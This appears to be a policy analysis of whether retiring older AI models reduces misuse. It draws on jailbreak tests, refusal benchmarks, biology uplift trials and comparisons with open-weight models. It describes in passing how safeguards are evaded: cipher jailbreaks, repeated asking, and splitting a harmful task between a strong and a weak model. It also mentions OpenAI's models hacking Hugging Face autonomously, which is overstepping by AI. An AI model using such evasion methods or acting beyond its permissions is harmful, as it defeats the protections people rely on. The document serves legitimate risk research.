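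For many potential misusers, the difference between the two systems is larger than the ratio indicates. Anyone who can find and follow a published jailbreak has a chance against the older system, whereas AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop an attack like the one on the newer system. Replacing the older system with the newer one would therefore stop many amateurs but only delay a specialist. This means that *p* in the earlier calculation of expected uplift, the chance that a model complies, depends on the person as well as the model.

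The fortyfold improvement over six months comes from a comparison of only two systems, so it shouldn't be treated as typical. AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made both. Companies can differ a lot even when their models are the same age. Davies gives about 30 minutes for one company's latest model and about five hours for another's, a tenfold difference. If the two systems AISI compared came from different companies, much of the improvement could be due to one developer being more careful than the other.

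Davies also calls working time a rough measure. An expert can get lucky or reuse an idea from an earlier target. If someone publishes an attack that took a long time to find, the next person can repeat it in minutes, unless the developer has found and blocked it.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, old and new. Newer safeguards have made jailbreaking harder but not impossible, and Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods. If developers withdrew every old model now, a determined expert could still jailbreak the newer ones.

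### New models that fail

In October 2025, NBC News tested several OpenAI models with a jailbreak it had found. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that models gave instructions for making explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents. o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight models oss-20b and oss-120b consistently agreed to help, according to the copy of NBC's article in the AI Incident Database. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, refused in all 20 tests.

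Three of the four models that failed came out within days of GPT-5, which resisted. They differ from it mainly in being smaller or free to download, and a rule that retired models by age would have left all three in place. The fourth, o4-mini, came out about four months before GPT-5, so its failure does fit the case against old models. But someone looking for the easiest model to exploit in October 2025 could have chosen one that was two months old.

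GPT-5 sometimes passes questions to other models, so a user who selects it in ChatGPT may not always get an answer from the model that resisted NBC's jailbreak.

GPT-5 might also fail occasionally despite refusing all 20 requests. If it had complied with 5% of such requests, it would still have had about a 36% chance of refusing 20 in a row. NBC's result is strong evidence that GPT-5 resisted this jailbreak much better than the other four models, which consistently complied, but it can't rule out a failure rate that someone could exploit by trying repeatedly. The result also covers only one jailbreak, and a different one might have ranked the models differently.

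### How developers score their own models

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Some cards include scores for both the new model and an older one, and these comparisons show smaller differences than AISI's.

OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on two collections of known jailbreaks. One came from people whose job was to attack its models, and the other, StrongReject, is an academic test built from common attacks. Both models performed about as well as their predecessor, o1, so a generation of progress in reasoning had brought no clear improvement in resistance to known jailbreaks. Six months later, o4-mini was among the models that NBC jailbroke, which shows that a score on known jailbreaks can be a poor predictor of resistance to new ones.

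Refusals can improve faster when a company works on them directly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares versions of GPT-5 from 15 August and 3 October 2025 on difficult requests for forbidden content. These requests test the refusals that a jailbreak tries to get around, though they weren't jailbreaks themselves. The table gives some of the scores, and higher is better.

| Category | August version | October version |
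|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

If the scores are shares of acceptable responses, the failure rate for sexual exploitation fell from 21.5% to 9% in seven weeks, and the rate for content involving minors fell by more than half. The extremism score got slightly worse, but the change is small enough that it could be chance. The older version was less than two months old, so this comparison, too, covers a much shorter period than most people have in mind when they argue about legacy models.

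OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Such a test tends to favour the newer model because it includes the older model's known failures but few of the newer model's, which are mostly still undiscovered. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore reflect how OpenAI chose the questions.

The Decoder's *Anthropics Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills* reports that, in Anthropic's comparisons, Sonnet 4.6 was significantly better than Sonnet 4.5 at resisting prompt injection, a problem related to jailbreaking. This supports Airia's advice that businesses move off older models. However, both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 completed simple spreadsheet tasks clearly linked to crime when they operated a computer through its screen, although they refused the same tasks in other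 settings. A new model's refusals may not immediately carry over to its new abilities.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). The audit covers the model's general behaviour, so it gives little indication of how long a skilled attacker would need to jailbreak it.

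### When the newer model does worse

The clearest contrary result comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 was more likely than its predecessors to give harmful responses and to continue risky conversations. Landymore singles out suicide and self-harm in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

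CCDH blames a change in how OpenAI trained GPT-5. Earlier models mostly either answered a dangerous question or refused it. GPT-5 uses what OpenAI calls "safe completion", which means helping as much as it can without causing harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), CCDH claims that this prevents fewer unsafe answers than plain refusal did. The group asked EU regulators to intervene over GPT-5, the newer model.

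This is consistent with NBC's finding that GPT-5 refused every request for help with weapons. A company can strengthen a model against people who want to poison others while making it more forthcoming with someone who has an eating disorder. The tests also differed, since CCDH counted harmful answers to a set of prompts, whereas NBC tried to get past refusals with a jailbreak. And OpenAI updated GPT-5 eleven days before CCDH published its findings, so if CCDH ran its tests before the update, it tested a version that many ChatGPT users no longer had.

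Even so, the result is a problem for supporters of retirement, because harm to users looked like their strongest argument. If CCDH is right, moving people from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 of that time would have exposed some vulnerable people to worse answers about self-harm, even if GPT-5 flattered them less. A developer that retires a model to protect its users needs to test the replacement on the harm in question, not rely on a general claim that the new model is safer.

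AISI also found little connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. In a competition run with the security company Gray Swan AI, people attacked a range of models. AISI compared how often a selection of these attacks worked on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies points out that the trend was slightly positive, so more capable models tended to be a little harder to break.

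AISI's figure is about capability and doesn't directly measure the effect of release date, since a new small model can be less capable than an old large one. But it does count against the common assumption that models will learn to refuse as they become more capable because they'll understand what the user is trying to do. AISI suggests that a more capable model may sometimes be easier to attack, since it can understand a disguised request that a weaker monitoring program misses.

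AISI and Davies think the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into them. Newer models are harder to jailbreak when companies have put more work into protecting them, which some companies haven't done. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. Age is therefore a rough guide to how easily a model can be jailbroken when comparing one careful company's models, but a poor guide across the industry.

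### Published attacks accumulate

Some of the gap in jailbreak resistance between old and new models exists because published jailbreaks for a model accumulate over time while its snapshot stays the same.

Suppose that two models are equally robust when they come out, and that every jailbreak published afterwards has a 10% chance of working on each. After three such jailbreaks, there is a 27% chance that at least one works on a given model. After 24, the chance is 92%. A tester who compared a two-year-old model with a three-month-old one, with one new jailbreak appearing each month, would find a huge difference even though the developer had learned nothing in between. (Real jailbreaks resemble one another, so the chance wouldn't rise this neatly.)

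This effect partly explains AISI's ten-minute result. The expert broke the older system with a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding it. To find out whether developers have become better at building safeguards, a tester would have to compare models at the same age, for example by attacking each one only with the methods known in its first month.

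If an older model is easy to jailbreak because three years of attacks on it have been published, that is still a reason to withdraw it or protect it better, since misusers can exploit the weakness whatever its cause. The buildup of published attacks matters more for planning what comes next, because it will happen to the replacement too. A developer that retires models for this reason will have to keep doing so, and a model that looks robust at launch may look much less robust by the time it is withdrawn.

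Tests that use lists of known jailbreaks also favour the newer model. Its developer has usually trained it against the published attacks, so it can score well on those and still fail against an unlisted one. AISI's expert avoided this problem by inventing a new attack for the newer system, which makes the seven hours more informative than a high score on a fixed list.

### Training or classifiers

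A test of a complete system also can't show which part stopped the attack. AISI credits the recent progress to several changes that companies made around the same time, including new safety training, monitoring programs such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks. Companies could apply all of these to an old model except the new safety training.

Researchers could separate the effect of training from that of classifiers by running the same attacks on an old and a new model, with and without the current classifier. The numbers below are invented to show what the results might look like.

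| Share of attacks that succeed | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the current classifier | 60% | 50% |
| With the current classifier | 8% | 5% |

Adding the new classifier to the old model would cut the success rate of attacks from 60% to 8%, which is 3 percentage points above the new model's rate with the same classifier. Better training might explain that remaining gap. Customers would normally see only two of these four results, the old model without the classifier and the new model with it, and the 55-point gap between them would look like a strong argument for retirement. If attacks on the old model still succeeded 40% of the time with the classifier, only a newer model would solve most of the problem.

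The published comparisons don't settle which of these is closer to the truth. OpenAI's finding that o3 and o4-mini were about on par with o1 suggests that a new generation doesn't always bring better trained refusals. The rapid changes in GPT-5's scores suggest that focused work can improve refusals quickly, though the scores don't show what OpenAI changed. Anthropic could test this for Claude by repeating the sexual-content test on Opus 4.6 with whatever safeguards now protect Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.6 then refused, Anthropic could fix this particular weakness without retiring the model.

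## How much harm an older model can do

A jailbreak leads to harm only if the model can then help the person who used it. A model that agrees to every request but gets the chemistry wrong may be less dangerous than one that refuses 19 requests in 20 but answers the other one correctly. Whether an older model is more dangerous than a newer one therefore depends on what it can do, and this varies greatly with the kind of harm.

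### A formula for expected harm

Multiplying the expected uplift from the earlier calculation by the number of attempts and the severity of the harm gives the expected harm through a model:

expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × uplift × severity

Attempts are the number of times people try to misuse the model for a given purpose. Uplift is how much the model's help increases a person's chance of succeeding, so an uplift of 0.2 adds 20 percentage points. Severity is the damage each success causes.

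The numbers in this table are invented. They assume 1,000 attempts on each model, all with a severity of 1.

| | Chance of getting past safeguards | Uplift | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 0.2 | 120 |
| New model | 5% | 0.9 | 45 |
| Old model, on a task it can't do | 60% | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the old model does nearly three times as much harm as the new one. In the last row, the task needs an ability that the old model lacks, so it does no harm however easily people can jailbreak it. The old model does less harm than the new one whenever its uplift is below 0.075.

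Persistence also changes which model does more harm. Suppose 1,000 people each try 20 times. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting past the new model's safeguards, about 64% of people succeed at least once, and the expected harm from the new model rises to about 577 units. Almost everyone gets past the old model's safeguards, but its low uplift limits the total to 200. Real tries aren't independent, and the developer may ban the account before the twentieth. On these numbers, casual misusers do more harm with the old model, while persistent ones do more with the new one.

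The 120 units are also not what a developer would prevent by withdrawing the old model, since some misusers would move to another tool.

### Sexual and abusive content

Models from 2024 and 2025 can easily write sexual or abusive text, which requires little more than fluent prose. Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, produced explicit text after the British researcher jailbroke it. Someone who wants to send a former partner a hundred threatening messages doesn't need the better writing a newer model might produce.

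When old and new models give the same uplift, any difference in harm comes from their safeguards. If both models in the example had an uplift of 0.2, the old one would still cause 120 units of harm and the new one only 10. Weaker refusals matter most for this kind of harm, so the argument for retirement is strong here. The severity varies enormously, though. An adult who gets a model to write erotica may harm nobody, while sexual material about a child or a real person who hasn't consented is serious.

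Generating images takes more capability than generating text, so an old image model's lack of skill can limit the harm it does in a way that an old text model's usually can't. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open image generator, would produce nudity but made unrealistic pictures. OpenAI's stronger DALL-E 3 refused to produce nudity.

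### Fraud

Most fraud needs only ordinary writing. A model from 2024 can draft a polite message that pretends to be from a bank, translate it into good Portuguese, and keep up a friendly conversation with the person who replies. The model may help only a little with each message, but a fraudster can send thousands of them, so the small gains add up.

The difference in safeguards probably matters less for fraud than for sexual content, because a request for a fraudulent message can look entirely innocent. For example, a request to remind a customer about an unpaid invoice doesn't show whether the invoice exists. If both models gave an uplift of 0.2, and the old one complied with 90% of such requests and the new one with 80%, then 1,000 attempts would produce 180 units of harm with the old model and 160 with the new one. Moving every fraudster to the new model would therefore prevent only a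 ninth of the harm.

Newer models could also increase the harm by doing more of the work. An older model writes the message, but a recent one can operate a computer, keep records of the victims and decide whom to contact next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 completed spreadsheet tasks clearly linked to crime when operating a computer. These conclusions about fraud are inferred from what the work requires. Testing them would require comparing how much money fraudsters make with each model, and a small difference in persuasiveness could matter over many thousands of messages.

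### Cyberattacks

An attacker who breaks into a computer system through a software flaw has to find the flaw and then exploit it by writing code that uses it to do damage. Models differ more in how well they exploit flaws than in how well they find them.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* compares recent models on OSS-Fuzz, a test of how well a model finds and exploits vulnerabilities with little human guidance. Opus 5 found vulnerabilities about as successfully as the older Mythos 5 but scored far lower on developing exploits, so the older model is more dangerous on this test.

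Each Opus release has been more capable than the last, even in areas where Anthropic tried to limit its ability. Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, yet Opus 5 improved substantially on them because it was more capable in general. An older Opus model should therefore be less capable at hacking than its successor, but ranking models across Anthropic's other products by release date could give the wrong order.

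Models from 2025 can already do some of this work. When Anthropic repeated the tests that had led to Fable 5's suspension, Haiku 4.5 produced the same demonstration exploit. That was one exploit for one vulnerability, and it doesn't mean Haiku 4.5 could plan and carry out an attack on a well-defended company. Models from 2024 could write working scripts, which could help a beginner attack a neglected website but would be of little use to a professional.

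The events that frightened people most involved newer models. *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article in the Irish Times, traces the industry's current worries to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos and to July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. An older model may give almost no help with attacks like that, but it may help almost as much as a new model with simple attacks on poorly protected targets.

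An old model's ability to analyse code also stays useful longer than its knowledge of particular vulnerabilities. An attacker can paste in a program written last week, and the model can look for flaws in it without having seen it before.

### Biological weapons

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They grew cells, assembled DNA and produced a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

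Half of them could use the internet but no language models. The other half had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. This group also got OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 when they came out. The models' safety classifiers were off. Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the trial are now retired or have a shutdown date.

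The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the measured uplift in the formula was about −0.014.

The participants with models seemed to get further before they failed. More of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped a little, though they may also have slightly hindered.

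Part of the trouble was that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner couldn't spot these mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle a pipette teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out.

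The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with models raising completion from 6.6% to about 17%, an uplift of roughly 0.11.

The study also left out much of what a real attacker must do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately rather than as part of one project. These omissions could hide uplift if models are good at planning and buying, or exaggerate its importance if most people would fail at the missing steps. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

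Anthropic takes a similar view of its own older models in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), which considers individuals or small groups trying to make known chemical or biological weapons. Opus 4.6 had the higher of two levels of protection, which includes real-time classifiers and a search for widely available jailbreaks. Sonnet 4, from May 2025, had only the lower level, which includes trained refusals and a way to report problems. Anthropic called Sonnet 4 "noticeably weaker" than Opus 4.6 in this field and rated the overall risk very low but not negligible. It deliberately gave Sonnet 4 weaker safeguards because the model could do less.

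By August, Anthropic was more worried about its best model, Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, including capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement, but it suggests that the large increase in biological danger came in 2026, after most of the models now facing retirement were released.

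Severity makes this picture less reassuring. Suppose a typical fraud has a severity of 1 and a successful biological attack a severity of 1 million. Using invented numbers again, 100,000 fraud attempts with a 90% chance of compliance and an uplift of 0.05 give 4,500 units of harm. Ten attempts at a biological attack, with a 60% chance of compliance and an uplift of only 0.001, give 6,000. An uplift that small might matter at this severity, but a trial with 153 people could not detect it. Someone can therefore accept the trial's result and still worry about older models.

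Better evidence will be slow to arrive. In the Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which evaluates models for AI companies, said that measuring a model's biological ability typically takes slow, expensive laboratory work, whereas researchers can test hacking on a computer. Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand said that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a biological weapon.

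### When a jailbreak makes the answers worse

A jailbroken model is often less useful than it would be if it had never refused, although the formula treats the two as equal. A jailbreak may bury the request in a long story or encode it in a cipher, and the model has to untangle the story or decode the cipher while it works out the answer.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss. Grading bomb instructions takes an expert and leaves room for argument, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. Then they jailbroke the models and counted the correct answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing refusals and reworded sums to be about bombs. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears:

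jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

A model that normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken has lost half its accuracy, so the tax is 50%.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the jailbreak method. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally answered about 94% of the school maths problems correctly. Under the worst jailbreak, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it gets an answer, it lost 91% of that accuracy and got fewer than one in ten problems right. Other methods caused almost no loss. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy. A jailbreak's success in getting answers did not predict whether those answers were right, so a misuser who judges a method by whether the model stops refusing may end up with wrong answers that are stated confidently.

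A later test suggests that this protection is disappearing. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score, but Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. Scores fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall.

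Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for more capable models when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. The two tests used different jailbreaks, which may explain the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude test hid the request in a cipher, and Haiku 4.5 couldn't decode some of the ciphers that Opus 4.5 could, so it had little chance of answering those requests.

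Applying these averages to the first example reduces the old model's harm from 120 units to about 80, and the new model's from 45 to about 42. The old model is still more dangerous, but by a smaller margin. This calculation treats Haiku 4.5 as typical of old models, which it may not be, because it is a small model and came out after Sonnet 4, which generally lost less. The tax seems to depend on capability, with age mattering only to the extent that older models are less capable.

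In practice, jailbreaking might still reduce an older model's accuracy less than a newer model's, even though the older model would lose more under the same jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues found that the more text a jailbreak added to a request, the more accuracy the model tended to lose. If an old model gives in to a simple request or a short role-play, the misuser doesn't need a cipher and loses little accuracy. Better safeguards on a newer model push attackers towards complicated methods that make its answers less accurate.

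Skilled attackers can also jailbreak new models without losing much of their capability. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, got past the current classifier in at least 92% of tests on three Claude models and reduced each model's accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making their best models less useful. However, the accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, which are a rough substitute for a real project. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, Opus 4.6's performance fell by an average of 40%.

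### An older model as the safer choice

Anthropic's products apply the idea that a less capable model is safer. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it passed flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8, but those about biology and chemistry now go to Opus 5. The switch is automatic by default on Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to set it up themselves.

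Anthropic says it uses Opus 5 as Fable 5's fallback for biology because Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's biological ability and so "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, so the company is choosing the fallback by ability, not age. It does the same for Opus 5.5, which passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

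These choices seem to be based on the older models' lower uplift, not on better refusals. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on harmful requests, yet Opus 5's flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8, which offers less uplift.

An older model can still help someone do harm, even if it helps less than a newer one. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it would receive, but in Anthropic's later tests it found the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. Sending high-risk requests to the older model makes most sense for the hardest tasks, where the gap between the models is widest.

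The arrangement also doesn't show that keeping poorly protected models is safe. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model when Fable 5 came out, and it has its own safeguards, which can block a request a second time. Supporters of retirement worry about models that have fallen further behind. Still, the arrangement is awkward for a rule based only on age, because a developer that withdrew every model as soon as it had a successor would have to block these requests outright, including the many from people with innocent reasons for asking.

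### When misusers combine models

A weak model can also make a strong one more dangerous. Jones and colleagues studied harmful tasks that a person can split into a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that is plainly harmful. The strong model does the difficult part without a jailbreak, and a weaker model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests does the easy part.

In one experiment, researchers used AI models to try to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. They tried 300 such tasks with weaker models alone and then with help from Claude 3 Opus, which never succeeded alone. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. For weaker models working alone, it gives each model's better result.

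| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3% of the time when it did both parts of the divided task, so dividing the task wasn't enough. Combining models raised the success rate, by amounts that ranged from modest to very large. Claude wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real attacks.

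This undermines the finding of zero uplift in the first table. A model that gives no uplift alone may give some when a stronger model does the difficult part, and its contribution can grow when a developer releases a better model to combine it with. To find out whether an old model is too weak to be dangerous, a company would have to test it together with current ones.

The choice of weak model mattered more than the choice of strong model. Llama 2 70B did almost as well with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, as with Opus (39% against 43%), but replacing Llama 2 70B with Llama 2 13B made the result far worse. A legacy model from 2025 is far more capable than any model in the left-hand column, so it could be a more useful partner if its refusals were weak. It might also need less help, as Mixtral did.

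People with violent aims already use more than one company's models. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. That doesn't show that they combined the models on a single task or chose older versions. A misuser looking for a compliant model also may not need a company's legacy model, since every weak model in the table is open-weight.

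## Whether open-weight models cancel the benefit

Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it where no company can see what they ask. If that model is as useful as the closed model a developer has just retired, people who were misusing the closed model can switch to it and lose very little.

Open-weight models cancel the benefit of retiring an older model only if one of them matches the retired model at the harmful task and has refusals that are weak or easy to remove. The misuser also has to be able to afford it, know how to run it, and be willing to switch. Researchers have measured capability and refusals fairly well, but they know much less about the cost and effort that would deter people.

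### Measuring risk against what is already available

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate marginal risk. They wanted to know how much danger a company adds by releasing a model's weights, beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
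2. Establish how much risk exists without the model.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. In their preliminary analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools. Open models added considerable risk in sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person.

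The same steps work for a retirement if the comparison is reversed to measure what a closed legacy model adds beyond the open ones. Claude Sonnet 4 is a useful case because Anthropic gave it only the lower of the company's two levels of protection and kept it on sale from May 2025 to June 2026.

If the threat is a beginner asking for technical help with a dangerous pathogen, retiring Sonnet 4 still leaves him with textbooks, videos, web search and other models. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA are one existing defence, and their checks work the same way whichever model the customer consulted.

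The evidence on added risk comes partly from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). *BioTIER* tested 52 models on 398 biology requests that a model should refuse from ordinary users, giving each model every request ten times. Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of them. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also refused fewer than 30%. On a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI, Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 and Opus 4, Sonnet 4's larger sibling, scored 143.4. Alibaba released this version of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, so for nearly eleven months before Sonnet 4's retirement, a misuser could have downloaded a model that was probably at least as capable in general and also answered most of these requests.

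Anthropic could have put a better classifier in front of Sonnet 4, but nobody can put one in front of every copy of Qwen3-235B. The main uncertainty is whether Sonnet 4 was better at virology than Qwen3-235B. Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right, and Epoch's index doesn't measure biology separately. On the available evidence, though, Sonnet 4 seems to have added little risk in its last year.

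Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The same limits apply to retirement decisions. Comparisons with open models also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about new open models, which people can alter after release in ways that weaken their protections. A closed snapshot stays the same while open models improve, so the risk it adds should usually shrink with age.

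### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on Epoch's index by an average of four months and 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate comes from tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got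 only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Closed models stay on sale much longer than this. The table pairs some of them each with an open-weight model that scored at least as high on Epoch's index. An earlier open model may have matched some of them, which would make the times in the last column longer.

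| Closed model | Released | Matched by | Months until matched | Months from match to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 3 | 9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 | 10 (due) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 | 8 (due) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 4 | 10 |
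| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 5 | 9 (due) |

Each closed model stayed on sale, or will have stayed, for at least eight months after an open-weight model caught up. Qwen3-235B already outscored Opus 4.1 on the day Opus 4.1 came out. (The scores have wide margins of error, so any single match could be off by some months.)

Faster retirement wouldn't have helped much either. The case for retiring a model begins when a safer successor is released, and by then open models have often matched the older one or come close. Kimi K2.5 matched Sonnet 4.5 three weeks before Sonnet 4.6 replaced it. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks before Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had announced Opus 4.5's retirement when it released Opus 4.6, with its usual 60 days' notice, customers would have lost the model about two weeks before an open equivalent appeared. GPT-5's successor came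 out five months before an open model matched GPT-5, but OpenAI's six-month notice period would have been longer than that.

These comparisons may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also notes that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. If each match took twice as long as in the table, open models would still have caught up with all four Claude models months before their retirement. They would have caught up with o3 only about a month before, and with GPT-5 not at all.

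### How readily open-weight models comply

None of the open-weight models that Marshall and colleagues tested refused half of the dangerous biology requests. The best of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%, while eight Claude configurations refused more than 90%. But many older closed models did no better than the open ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 generation refused about 11% to 26%.

Marshall and colleagues also studied "model shopping", in which a misuser takes a refused question to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 requests. Adding five more models raised the total to 388, and every model in the test refused the other ten. Withdrawing all the closed models in the study, old and new, would therefore have left at most nine more requests unanswered. However, some of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers may have been wrong where a stronger model's would have been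 right.

Whether GLM-5.2 refuses a hacking request depends on how openly malicious the request is. CAISI found that the model refused most requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and that published jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, and AISI got past those refusals by asking again.

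Some open-weight models are quite good at refusing to help terrorists. The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism describes a pilot test of 27 models in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and the article concludes that whether a model is open or closed "is not the fault line". In a larger test in October 2026, 81 of 134 models fully answered at least some of what an attacker would need to know, and another 51 gave useful advice, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open and closed models again had similar scores.

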